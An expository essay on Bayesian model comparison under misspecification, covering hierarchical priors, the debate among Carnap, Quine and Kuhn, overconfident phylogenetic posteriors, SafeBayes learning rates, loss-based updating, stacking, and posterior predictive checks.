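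More data helps here, but only as it helps with bad prior odds. Once there are enough readings, widening the prior tenfold divides the second model's odds by ten, however many more arrive. If the true mean isn't zero, the evidence eventually outweighs that factor. Before then, which model the agent favors can depend on a prior width that it chose more or less for convenience. Kass and Raftery recommend checking how sensitive the conclusions are to the priors, which will at least reveal the problem.

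Models with different variables are also difficult to compare, because a Bayes factor has to compare the probabilities that two models give to the same data. In the barometer example, one model might give probabilities only for storms, and another for both readings and storms. If both have the frequencies exactly right, the first model's likelihood over 100 days will typically be about 10¹⁶ times higher, only because it has less to predict. For a fair comparison, the agent must either ignore the readings or extend the first model to cover them. An unobserved variable such as air pressure doesn't cause this problem, since the agent can average over its possible values.

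A parameter with the same name in two models can mean different things. Gelman and Shalizi describe models of US voting in which each state has its own intercept, a number that measures how Republican it is. If income has the same effect in every state, the difference between two states' intercepts applies to voters at every income. If the effect of income varies by state, the difference applies only to voters with middle incomes. So the agent can't simply carry its beliefs about the intercepts from one model to the other.

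Choosing between models can also take much more computation than learning within one. To estimate the chance of heads, an agent only has to count heads and tails. To choose a causal graph, it has to consider every possible graph, each with its own marginal likelihood, and there are 25 graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 2001 that it would be a waste of time to begin every investigation by considering all the hypotheses that might come up.

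Henderson and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't have to list all the hypotheses. It can use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one hypothesis and repeatedly proposes random changes. For each change, the agent compares the old and new hypotheses by prior times likelihood, then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the ratio. If the proposals are suitable, the agent visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities in the long run. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the search may never reach most of the hypotheses, and they count the reduced computation as an advantage. This is true as long as the neglected hypotheses are bad. But if the search hasn't yet found the true model, that model has no influence on what the agent does, even if its prior probability is high.

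### Learning abstract theories

So far, the agent has started with a list of models and a prior for each. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the agent also learns the prior by treating it as another unknown with its own prior. This is the strongest case for the view that an agent can learn its framework by updating.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, start from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some bags held only black marbles and the others only white. A single black marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is black. This inference requires having learned that bags in general are uniform in colour. Kemp and colleagues call such knowledge an overhypothesis, because it determines which hypotheses about the new bag are plausible.

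Their model has three levels. The lowest contains the share of black marbles in each bag. The second contains two numbers, *β*, the average share of black across all bags, and *α*, which is small if each bag is nearly uniform and large if the bags all have similar mixtures. The third is a fixed prior on *α* and *β*. If the agent knew *α* and *β*, then after drawing one black marble from a new bag it would expect the share of black marbles in that bag to be

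$$\frac{1+\alpha\beta}{1+\alpha}$$

An agent that can't learn at the second level, with *α* fixed at 1 and *β* at one half, expects 75% whatever it has seen in other bags. The hierarchical agent expects 99% after seeing ten all-black and ten all-white bags, because it has learned that *α* is close to zero. If the earlier bags were all mixed, with about a quarter of the marbles black, it learns that *α* is large, and one black marble hardly changes its forecast.

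People reason in a similar way. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and co-authors asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. The participants concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but not that most of it was obese, and often explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe while weight varies a lot.

The agent can learn the general fact before it knows much about any particular bag. Kemp and colleagues calculate that if it can draw only 64 marbles, it learns most about uniformity by taking two from each of 32 bags. Taking one from each of 64 bags would teach it nothing about uniformity, since a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed. This fits a 2002 experiment in which Linda Smith and co-authors taught 17-month-old children four invented categories, with only two objects in each. The two objects had the same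 shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Afterwards, the children saw an object from a new category and had to choose another of the same kind from three. They chose the one with the same shape about two thirds of the time, which children don't normally do even at 19 months.

The model fits another result less well. Children who had the same training without names for the categories didn't generalise to new categories, although the model predicts that they would if they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood the grouping, but can't tell from their data whether this is right.

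Henderson and colleagues apply the idea to scientific theories. In their main example, the lowest level contains particular curves, the next contains the number of terms a curve may have, and the top contains two ways of building curves, from powers of *x* or from sine waves. They generated noisy data from a cubic polynomial. With few observations, the agent preferred sine waves, but it came to favour polynomials, the correct family, as the data accumulated. Either family can approximate any reasonable curve as closely as one likes, so fit alone couldn't decide between them, and the result depended mostly on the penalty for flexibility.

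An agent can learn a causal framework in the same way. Henderson and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Vikash Mansinghka and co-authors that used 16 variables, some diseases and the rest symptoms. All the causal arrows ran from diseases to symptoms. After only 20 cases, a hierarchical agent had learned this pattern, though it couldn't yet identify any particular arrow. After a few more, it identified the arrows almost perfectly. An agent with a uniform prior over all graphs kept giving substantial probability to arrows that didn't exist, including some from symptoms to diseases.

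### The top level

Such an agent has learned something that would be part of a simpler agent's framework. But Henderson and colleagues accept that their method is valid only if the hierarchy stays fixed during the investigation. Kemp and colleagues also specify their top level in advance. Ideally, they would keep adding levels until the knowledge at the top was simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

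The objection is stronger than it first appears, because one can remove the hierarchy without changing any of the agent's predictions. For a particular curve *h*, with a number of terms $T_1$ and a way of building curves $T_2$, one just adds up the ways of arriving at it:

$$P(h)=\sum_{T_1,\,T_2}P(h \mid T_1)\,P(T_1 \mid T_2)\,P(T_2)$$

An agent that started with this one-level prior would always make the same forecasts as the hierarchical agent. In the marble example, the equivalent prior covers the contents of all the bags together, so what the agent finds in one bag is evidence about the others. The hierarchy is a good way to construct such a prior, which can be much better than one that treats every bag separately. But the prior still gives zero probability to anything the hierarchy can't produce.

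Suppose the bags stand in a row and alternate between all black and all white. The agent will correctly learn that each bag holds a single colour and that half the bags are black. But in its model the order of the bags doesn't matter, so however many it opens, it will still give even odds on the colour of the next one, as in the alternating coin example.

To explain why a learner's ideas seem to grow, Kemp and colleagues distinguish the hypotheses it is currently considering, which can increase, from all those it could reach given any possible input, which are fixed. Henderson and colleagues add that many apparent revolutions in science may only bring out possibilities already implicit in earlier theories. They may well be right, and if so, a sufficiently rich hierarchy could account for many of these changes. But an agent that updates within it couldn't tell when it had reached the hierarchy's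 limits.

### Carnap, Quine and Kuhn

Long before anyone built these models, philosophers argued over whether changing a framework is a kind of learning. Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, distinguished internal questions, asked within a framework, from external questions about the framework as a whole. His frameworks are languages with rules for testing statements. People who have adopted a language for physical things can investigate whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk. Carnap considered the choice to talk about physical things at all a practical decision, which can be advisable or inadvisable but not true or false.

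Evidence can still influence the decision. Carnap says that common observations strongly suggest using three coordinates for space but don't force us to. If investigators confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, it might be advisable to use four. He would describe this only as a reason to adopt the new framework, not as evidence that it was true.

Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, replied that the boundary between questions about a framework and questions within it depends on notation. "Are there numbers?" is about a whole category in a language that reserves special variables for numbers. If the variables range over all classes, including numbers, it is an ordinary question about which classes exist, like whether there are prime numbers above a hundred. Quine also rejected the underlying distinction between statements true by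 virtue of language and statements true by virtue of fact. He thought frameworks and hypotheses differ in degree, and he would not agree that choosing a framework is a matter of convenience unless Carnap said the same of every scientific hypothesis.

The coin example partly supports Quine. "Fair or free?" is a question about models if the agent writes down two models, and a question about a parameter if it writes down one prior with extra probability at 0.5, but the coin and the agent's forecasts are the same either way. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched, and at least one of those points holds for a Bayesian agent. However the agent writes its hypotheses, it gives the whole set a probability of 1, and no evidence can lower that by Bayes' rule, so if the agent ever replaces the set, it must do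 so for some other reason.

Thomas Kuhn, author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought that changing frameworks is quite different from working within one. In Gelman and Shalizi's summary, a paradigm is a solved problem that serves as a model for solving others, and it comes with assumptions about which questions and answers are acceptable. During "normal science", researchers solve puzzles without questioning these assumptions, and they set aside most anomalies, the results that don't fit. If enough anomalies accumulate, a crisis follows, and some scientists adopt a new paradigm that gives old terms new meanings. Kuhn compared the change to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit.

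Gelman and Shalizi loosely compare normal science to updating within a model, and a revolution to discarding the model after it fails a check. They don't take the comparison far, since Kuhn would have counted most changes of statistical model as puzzle-solving, which is part of normal science. They also note that detailed historical studies have found the breaks to be less sharp than Kuhn described. They think small revolutions happen all the time, sometimes several in a couple of hours of work on one problem, and large ones every few decades.

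Henderson and colleagues think one process is enough. In their hierarchy, evidence supports a high-level theory through the specific hypotheses the theory generates, so belief in the theory changes indirectly but by the same rule. Wesley Salmon made a related proposal in 1990, that scientists could choose between paradigms by Bayes' rule, with priors that reflect preferences such as simplicity. Gelman and Shalizi object that the usual problems with model probabilities are worse for paradigms, because each paradigm is compatible with a wide range of specific theories, and that it is very hard to write down a prior that captures a real preference for simplicity. They also point out that if scientists now give a paradigm a positive probability by Bayes' rule, they must always have given it one, even before anyone had stated it.

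## When every candidate model is wrong

If one of an agent's models is true, Bayes' rule normally leads the agent to settle on it as data accumulate. If all the models are wrong, the agent can become certain of one when others are just as good, and it can keep moving towards worse models as more data arrive. This can happen even though Berk's theorem would suggest that the agent ends up with the best of them.

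### Too much certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists use Bayesian model choice to work out how species are related. Each candidate combines a tree, which shows the order in which lineages split, with a model of how DNA changes along the branches. One of the possible trees is true, but the model of DNA change is always a simplification, so every candidate is wrong, even if its tree is right.

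Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, tried to explain why Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees look too certain. The first such analysis used 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes and gave one tree a posterior probability of 0.9999. The tree was biologically reasonable, but 739 sites seemed too few for such confidence. Biologists now commonly print these probabilities only when they are below 100%, because most of them are 100%. Some of this certainty must be misplaced, since the same data can strongly support conflicting trees under different models of DNA change.

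Yang and Zhu consider a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The models are equally wrong, like the earlier pair 0.25 and 0.75. After 1,000 flips, the agent gives one of them more than 99% probability in 73% of data sets, and after a million flips it does so in 99%. They show that the same problem affects models with parameters to estimate. Suppose two models estimate the mean of readings whose variance is 1, but one assumes a variance of 4 and the other about 0.39. These models are also equally wrong, and with enough data the agent becomes certain of one of them, with a 50% chance for each.

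The outcome is different if the models make the same predictions at their best-fit values. Suppose a balance has no bias, but its bias is negative in one model and positive in the other, with the size unknown in both. Both models fit best as the bias approaches zero, where their predictions are the same. The agent's probabilities for the two models then vary from one data set to the next, however many weighings it has. If it knows the variance of the readings, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so it is more than 99% sure of one model in only 2% of data sets. If it assumes a ninth of the true variance, it is that sure in about 44% of them.

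A similar problem arises with evolutionary trees. Suppose three lineages split from their common ancestor at the same moment. Each of the three candidate trees has one lineage splitting off first, but can match the truth by shrinking the time between the two splits to zero. Most biologists would want the trees' probabilities to approach one third each, but in simulations they keep fluctuating, and sometimes one tree gets strong support from data that contain no evidence for it.

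An agent can also become confident in the worse of two models when both are almost equally far from the truth. If the coin models are 0.42 and 0.6, the agent eventually settles on 0.42, which is closer to the truth. After 1,000 flips, though, it is more than 99% sure of 0.6 in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of this mistake exceeds 1% at every sample size from 36 flips to 11,611. The mistake happens because the two models err in opposite directions. If the models are 0.4 and 0.42, which err in the same direction, the agent settles on the better one without such reversals.

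Yang and Zhu conclude that this may be a major cause of the excessive certainty about trees. Their mathematics shows that it could be, but not which published trees are affected. That depends on how similar the candidates' KL divergences from the true process are, and nobody knows that process.

### A regression that gets worse with more data

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure that doesn't depend on ties. Their agent predicts a number *y* from a number *x*. Each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, *x* is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and *y* is pure noise with mean 0. On tails, both are exactly 0. The best prediction of *y* is therefore 0, whatever *x* is.

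The agent's models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with normally distributed noise around the curve. They are wrong only in that their noise has the same variance at every *x*. The simplest model, a flat line, contains the best hypothesis, which is a line at 0 with half the variance of the noisy points. This hypothesis has the smallest KL divergence and the smallest squared error, and its variance equals its average squared error. The agent's prior favours low degrees, so the flat line starts with a large share of the probability.

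After 100 points, the agent nevertheless predicts with a curve that swings well away from zero. If it had seen only the noisy points, it would have predicted well. The fifty or so points that lie exactly on the correct line cause the error.

In their main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the powers of *x* with 50 separate variables, of which only the first four affect *y*. Half the points were again exactly zero. Over 30 runs, the agent typically put most of its probability on models with more and more variables as the data came in, instead of settling on the four that matter. In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the agent's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until it had seen 100 points. The agent also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when it had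 100 variables to choose from.

When the noise was constant, the same agent did very well, and going from 50 variables to 100 made almost no difference. So the penalty for flexibility works as it should when one of the models is true. It fails here because the agent wrongly assumes that the noise is constant, as most users of regression routinely do.

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their artificial data to cause overfitting. The effect is smaller, but remains, if the easy points have a little scatter. They also cite a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who found the same kind of overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution data, where the noise seems to vary. Several standard non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model also did badly on the artificial data, including cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back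 from fitting.

### Why a mixture of bad hypotheses can win

A marginal likelihood scores a model's forecasts, each of which averages over all the hypotheses in the model. Such a mixture can predict better than any of its members. For a fair coin, the hypotheses that heads has probability 0.25 and 0.75 each have an average log loss of 0.837 per flip, but an equal mixture of them gives heads a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of only 0.693.

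In the regression, a mixture can combine many complicated curves that all pass close to zero at *x* = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Each curve's noise level is the same at every *x*, but the disagreement between curves adds to the spread of the combined forecast, so the forecast is narrow at *x* = 0 and wider elsewhere. The true process also has this pattern of spread, which no single hypothesis in the set can reproduce.

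This can outweigh bad predictions. In the experiment, the noisy points have variance 0.05, so the best single hypothesis has variance 0.025 everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the mixture has variance 0.01 at *x* = 0 and 0.02 elsewhere, and that its average prediction is off by 0.1 away from zero. It then gains 0.46 in log score over the best hypothesis at each easy point and loses 0.39 at each noisy one. Over 100 points, its net gain is about 3.5, which multiplies its odds by more than 30. Bayes' rule therefore favours the complicated models, even though their average curve is wrong.

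Grünwald and van Ommen call it "hypercompression" when the mixture's total log score beats that of the best single hypothesis. In one of their runs, the mixture was ahead by more than 30 after about 90 data points. Under the agent's prior, the chance of such a lead was less than $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion.

The agent does well on log score. Its total log loss is still guaranteed to exceed the best hypothesis's loss by no more than a limited amount. Because the parameters here are continuous, that limit is no longer fixed, but on average it grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. The agent does better than this guarantee requires. However, a good log score normally goes with a small squared error only for single hypotheses, not for mixtures of them.

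The experiment also shows why theorems about convergence to the best fit need conditions. If no mixture of the agent's hypotheses has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than the best single hypothesis, the agent can achieve a good log score only by moving its probability towards hypotheses that fit about as well as the best one. If some mixture does fit better, the agent can achieve a good log score while spreading its probability over bad hypotheses. For models with infinitely many parameters, the known theorems rule this out with considerably stronger assumptions than they would need if the model were correct. Grünwald and van Ommen checked one of the weakest such conditions, published by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker in 2013, and found that the regression in their experiment violates it.

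These results are consistent with Berk's theorem, which concerns unlimited data and doesn't specify how long recovery takes. With a fixed number of variables, the agent does recover, as the theorem would suggest. But the delay grew with the number of variables, so Grünwald and van Ommen expect that with infinitely many the agent would never recover. They didn't prove this, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

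### A learning rate below 1

One remedy is to make the agent learn more cautiously by raising the likelihood to a power *η*, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e)\;\propto\;P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

At *η* = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at *η* = 0 the agent never learns. At *η* = 0.4, ten observations count as much as four normally would. For the agent choosing between 0.25 and 0.75, seeing five more heads than tails gives odds of 9 to 1 instead of 243 to 1.

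The right rate depends on the true process, so the agent has to estimate it. Grünwald had proposed a method called SafeBayes in 2012, and he and van Ommen applied it to their regression. It works as follows:

1. Choose a range of candidate rates. In the main experiment they ran from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the posterior from the earlier observations at that rate.
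3. Find the log loss one would expect on the next observation after drawing a *single* hypothesis at random from this posterior and predicting with it.
4. Add up these losses and choose the rate with the smallest total.

The third step is what makes the method work. If $\Pi_{i-1}$ is the posterior before observation $y_i$, the ordinary Bayesian score and the SafeBayes score are

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi_{i-1}}\big[q_\theta(y_i)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi_{i-1}}\big[-\log q_\theta(y_i)\big]$$

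The ordinary Bayesian score is low when the mixture of hypotheses predicts well, even if no single hypothesis does. The SafeBayes score can be low only if the posterior favours hypotheses that predict well by themselves. For a fair coin and equal weights on heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the mixture correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the ordinary score averages 0.693 while the SafeBayes score averages 0.837. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the learning rate by the ordinary score instead, the agent kept predicting badly.

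Why should a lower rate help at all? Let $\tilde\theta$ be the best-fit parameter, and imagine replacing each hypothesis $q_\theta$ with

$$q(y)\left(\frac{q_\theta(y)}{q_{\tilde\theta}(y)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The agent can't compute this, because it contains the true distribution *q*. But *q* and $q_{\tilde\theta}$ are the same for every $\theta$, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and ordinary updating on the new hypotheses gives exactly the cautious posterior. The new hypothesis for $\tilde\theta$ is *q*, so the cautious agent is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian with a correct model as long as the probabilities in each new hypothesis add up to no more than 1. For a fair coin and the hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6, this condition holds if *η* is below about 0.34.

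In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 after 100 points, and the agent predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed roughly twice as many points as it would with a correct model, which is as good as one could expect because half the points carried almost no information.

SafeBayes does little harm when the model is correct. In the main experiment, it performed slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. A low learning rate slows learning by a constant factor because the agent discounts evidence it could have trusted. In a second experiment, SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayes even with a correct model, because the prior implied much larger effects than the real ones and the lower learning rate happened to compensate.

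A lower rate can also correct an agent's stated uncertainty. With a rate of 1/4, the agent that assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 4 would report intervals of the right width. But Jewson points out that a single rate can't in general do this for several parameters at once, because one may need a lower rate than another.

The learning rate doesn't change which hypothesis fits best or add new hypotheses. A fixed rate also doesn't prevent false certainty about equally wrong models. With the coin models 0.4 and 0.6, the share of data sets in which the agent is more than 99% sure of one model after 1,000 flips falls from 73% to 36% when the learning rate is 0.4. After a million flips, the share is about 98% even at that rate. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes can't handle every misspecification problem.

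### Updating by a loss function

Even an agent that finds the best-fit parameter may have no use for it, since a few outliers can move it a long way. Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed in 2016 that the agent should update on whatever loss it cares about. As Jewson explains, they start from the fact that the ordinary posterior solves an optimisation problem. Among all possible distributions over the parameter, it has the smallest sum of two terms, the expected log loss on the data and the KL divergence from the prior. Nothing in this description requires the model to be true, so one can replace the log loss with another loss $\ell$, multiplied by a weight *w*. The solution is then

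$$p_\ell(\theta \mid e)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,e^{-w\,\ell(e,\theta)}$$

With log loss, this update is Bayes' rule when *w* = 1 and Bayes' rule with a learning rate when *w* is smaller. If the loss is a sum over observations and *w* stays fixed, it gives the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches, as ordinary updating does.

When the instrument mistakenly recorded 1% of its readings as 100, an agent that assumed a normal distribution estimated the mean as 1. If it instead used a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance from the estimate, such as one designed by John Tukey, the mistaken readings would have no influence and its estimate would converge on 0. The agent may not need a model of the data. Jewson cites a 2017 study by Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin that used only a loss function to estimate the smallest improvement from a treatment that patients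 would consider worthwhile.

Many of these losses lead to the true parameter when the model is correct, but less efficiently. When the noise is normal, Tukey's loss with its usual cut-off needs about 5% more readings than the ordinary mean for the same precision.

Setting *w* is harder. The log loss has a fixed scale because probabilities must add up to 1, but other losses have no natural scale. Doubling the loss leaves the best parameter value unchanged but roughly halves the posterior variance, making the agent more confident. Jewson's March 2026 review lists several ways to choose *w*, such as setting it so that 95% intervals cover their target in about 95% of repeated samples. He describes the field as new and fast-moving, and notes that the general rule does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty.

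The agent also has to choose the loss, and when the model is wrong, different losses lead to different answers. In the regression, Grünwald and van Ommen found that a version of SafeBayes that updates on squared error alone predicts well, but the agent can't use it to judge how large its errors will be, since squared error contains no estimate of the noise.

### Weighting models by how well they predict

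Stacking, a method that David Wolpert introduced in 1992, replaces the models' probabilities with weights that depend on what each model adds to a combined forecast. In the version for probability forecasts, the agent chooses non-negative weights $w_k$ that sum to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

where $y_{-i}$ stands for all the observations except $y_i$. Because each model has to predict an observation that it wasn't fitted to, a flexible model gets no credit for memorising the data.

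Suppose the agent has two models of a coin, one with a 0.25 chance of heads and one with a 0.75 chance. It gives them equal prior probabilities and sees 100 flips. The table shows the weight it then gives the 0.75 model and the chance of heads it forecasts for the next flip.

| Method | Weight and forecast after 52 heads | Weight and forecast after 70 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 99%, 74% | 100%, 75% |
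| Learning rate of 0.4 | 85%, 68% | 100%, 75% |
| Stacking | 54%, 52% | 90%, 70% |

If the coin is fair, 52 heads is a typical result, and only stacking gives a forecast close to 50%. When several models are wrong in opposite directions, stacking keeps the agent from putting all its weight on one of them. But if the coin's true chance of heads is 0.75, 70 heads is a typical result, and Bayes' rule gives the right forecast while stacking still puts 10% of the weight on the wrong model. Stacking's weights depend on the observed frequency of heads, so their errors shrink only with the square root of the number of flips, whereas the Bayesian odds in favor of the right model grow exponentially. Stacking can also take much more computation, because the agent has to refit every model with each observation left out, or approximate the result.

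Stacked forecasts can only be mixtures of the listed models. If the coin strictly alternates, the agent learns to forecast 50% and misses the pattern. The criterion is again the log score of a mixture, so a good stacked score doesn't by itself imply a small squared error. If the goal is a small squared error, the agent can choose the weights to minimize that instead.

### An agent that updates more and more slowly

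An agent can also learn a mixture one observation at a time. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that psychologists proposed in the 1960s to describe how people revise their beliefs. After each observation, the agent works out what Bayes' rule would have it believe, but moves only part of the way there:

$$\text{new belief}=(1-\gamma_n)\times\text{old belief}+\gamma_n\times\text{Bayesian update}$$

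The weight $\gamma_n$ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/*n*, but it must not shrink so fast that the agent effectively stops learning. Some experiments suggest that people react less to each new observation as they collect more.

Bervoets and colleagues prove that, for finitely many hypotheses and independent observations, the agent's forecasts converge with probability 1 to the mixture of hypotheses closest to the truth. The agent with the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would come to forecast that a fair coin lands heads half the time, although 0.5 isn't one of its hypotheses.

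For example, if the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, an agent that gives 0.75 a probability of 90% forecasts heads with a 70% chance. Under Bayes' rule, a head would raise the 90% to 96%, and a tail would lower it to 75%. Since the coin is fair, the average of the two is about 86%, so the agent is pulled back towards the middle on average. An ordinary Bayesian takes such large steps that random swings overwhelm this pull. With ever smaller steps, the swings average out and the agent settles at 50%.

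The learning rate in SafeBayes also makes the agent cautious, but its long-run effect is different. Bervoets and colleagues show that, for a finite list with a single best hypothesis, an agent with a learning rate below 1 becomes certain of the same hypothesis as an ordinary Bayesian. A fixed learning rate scales down every change in the log odds by the same factor, but the log odds still grow without limit. The slow rule instead averages the probabilities themselves.

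If the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent still finds it, though this can be extremely slow. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.75 and the agent starts at even odds between 0.25 and 0.75. With weights of 1/*n*, it will typically still assign about 6% probability to the wrong value after a million flips, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would be practically certain after a hundred. Weights that shrink more slowly, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, speed this up. Unlike with Bayes' rule, the agent's final belief can also depend on the order of the observations and on whether they arrive together or one by one.

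An agent can forecast accurately and still hold inaccurate beliefs about the state of the world. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two possible states and a signal that appears two thirds of the time in the true one. The agent thinks the signal has a 10% chance in the true state and a 90% chance in the other. An ordinary Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slow agent ends up giving the true state a probability of 7/24, or 29%. If the agent instead expects the signal 90% of the time in the true state and 10% in the other, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, but the slow agent gives it a probability of only 17/24, or 71%. In both cases, the slow agent correctly forecasts that the signal will appear two thirds of the time.

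The rule also leaves causal errors in place. In another of their examples, an agent thinks that diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. Each of its hypotheses makes diet and sleep uncorrelated, but a mixture of such hypotheses can reproduce any correlation between the two. The slow agent therefore learns the correct joint distribution. Bervoets and colleagues say that it converges to the correct causal model, but this overstates the result. Every hypothesis in the mixture still has no arrow from diet to sleep, so the agent would expect a change of diet to leave its sleep unchanged.

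## Testing a model against its own predictions

Stacking, lower learning rates and slower updating change how an agent weighs its hypotheses, but none of them shows that it needs new ones. The posterior doesn't show this either, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 however badly every hypothesis predicted the data. If two hypotheses with equal priors give the data probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, their posterior probabilities are 67% and 33%. The posterior is the same if they give the data probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, describes the posterior as showing only which parameter values are "less bad" than the others.

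An agent can test its model by simulating data from it and checking whether the observed data are unusual by comparison. A low total probability isn't a warning by itself, since even the correct model of a fair coin gives any particular run of 100 flips a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

### Posterior predictive checks

Suppose an agent flips a coin 100 times and gets 50 heads, but the result changes from heads to tails or back only 20 times. The agent models the flips as independent with a constant chance of heads, and puts a uniform prior on that chance. Its posterior is centred on 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.60. Any other sequence of 100 flips with 50 heads would have given the same posterior.

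A posterior predictive check compares the data with what the fitted model would produce:

1. Choose a test quantity *T*, which is a number one can calculate from any data set. Here it is the number of changes.
2. Draw a parameter value at random from the posterior.
3. Use that value to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
4. Calculate *T* for the simulated data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, and see where the real value of *T* falls among the simulated ones.

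If *y* is the real data and $y^{\text{rep}}$ a simulated replication, the simulations come from

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y)=\int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

The share of replications with a *T* at least as extreme as the real one is the posterior predictive p-value.

The result could change from one flip to the next at 99 points, and the expected number of changes under the fitted model is about 49, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual number, 20, is nearly six standard deviations lower, and the probability of a result that low under the model is less than one in a million. The agent has the right value for the parameter, but its model is wrong. It will forecast a 50% chance of heads on every flip unless it switches to a model in which each flip can depend on the one before. With that model, it would estimate that the coin repeats its last result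 about 79% of the time.

A textbook test of whether trials are independent is to count how often the outcome switches from one trial to the next. Ladislas Nalborczyk, in *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, applies it to 90 appointments for a psychology study, of which participants kept 55. The record switches between presence and absence 28 times, while the fitted model predicts about 42 switches and a 0.7% probability of 28 or fewer. Neighbouring appointments tended to have the same outcome, probably because attendance varied with the time of day.

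*The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces posterior predictive checking to Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984. In 1980, George Box proposed simulating from the prior instead of the posterior. The lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* quote his view that statisticians need Bayes' theorem to estimate parameters, assuming the model is adequate, and frequentist methods to criticise the model itself.

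### Gelman and Shalizi's argument

Gelman and Shalizi, whose paper reached its final form in 2013, argue that checks do something updating can't. They compare the situation to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one person relies on another whose aims differ from their own. Here the principal is a scientist, and the agent is the idealised Bayesian that analyses the scientist's data. Their argument has five steps:

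1. The idealised Bayesian is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, and it learns only by updating.
2. The scientist doesn't believe this. In social science, a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model in use, and however many models one thinks of, there are others one hasn't thought of.
3. When every hypothesis is false, updating favours the ones that fit best. Their answer to the scientist's question may be nearly right or badly wrong.
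4. The posterior doesn't reveal which, so the scientist has to compare the fitted model directly with the data.
5. If the model fails, the scientist replaces or expands it, which updating within the original set could never do.

They conclude that good Bayesian practice resembles Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers deduce predictions from a theory and try to refute them. Updating derives what the model implies once the data have fixed its parameters, and the check tests those implications.

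In 1995 the statistician Mark Schervish gave the orthodox answer, that anyone willing to consider models outside their set should enlarge the set and update over it. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody could list every distribution that might be correct, or compute with such a list. Their reply rests on practical limits that any real agent has, so it leaves open whether an unlimited Bayesian would need to check its model.

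Gelman and Shalizi aren't trying to prove that their models are false, since they already know that. They want to find out how a model fails, and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about. In their study of US voting, they first assumed that income had the same effect in every state. If *x* is a voter's income category, from −2 to 2, the chance of voting Republican in state *s* was

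$$\Pr(\text{Republican})=\text{logit}^{-1}(a_s+b\,x)$$

where the inverse logit converts any number into a probability. They then plotted the survey averages for each income category in each state against the fitted curves, and the curves didn't fit. So they gave each state its own slope, $b_s$. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi never calculated a posterior probability for either model. After the 2008 election, they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups, and the model with separate slopes failed in turn, so they allowed the effect of income to be curved.

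A check can also show that researchers are estimating the wrong thing. Gelman and Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects state legislatures. They began with the usual assumption that redistricting shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. A graph showed that a state's earlier partisan bias predicted its later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. Redistricting mainly reduced bias towards either party, and a model with a constant shift has no parameter for that effect.

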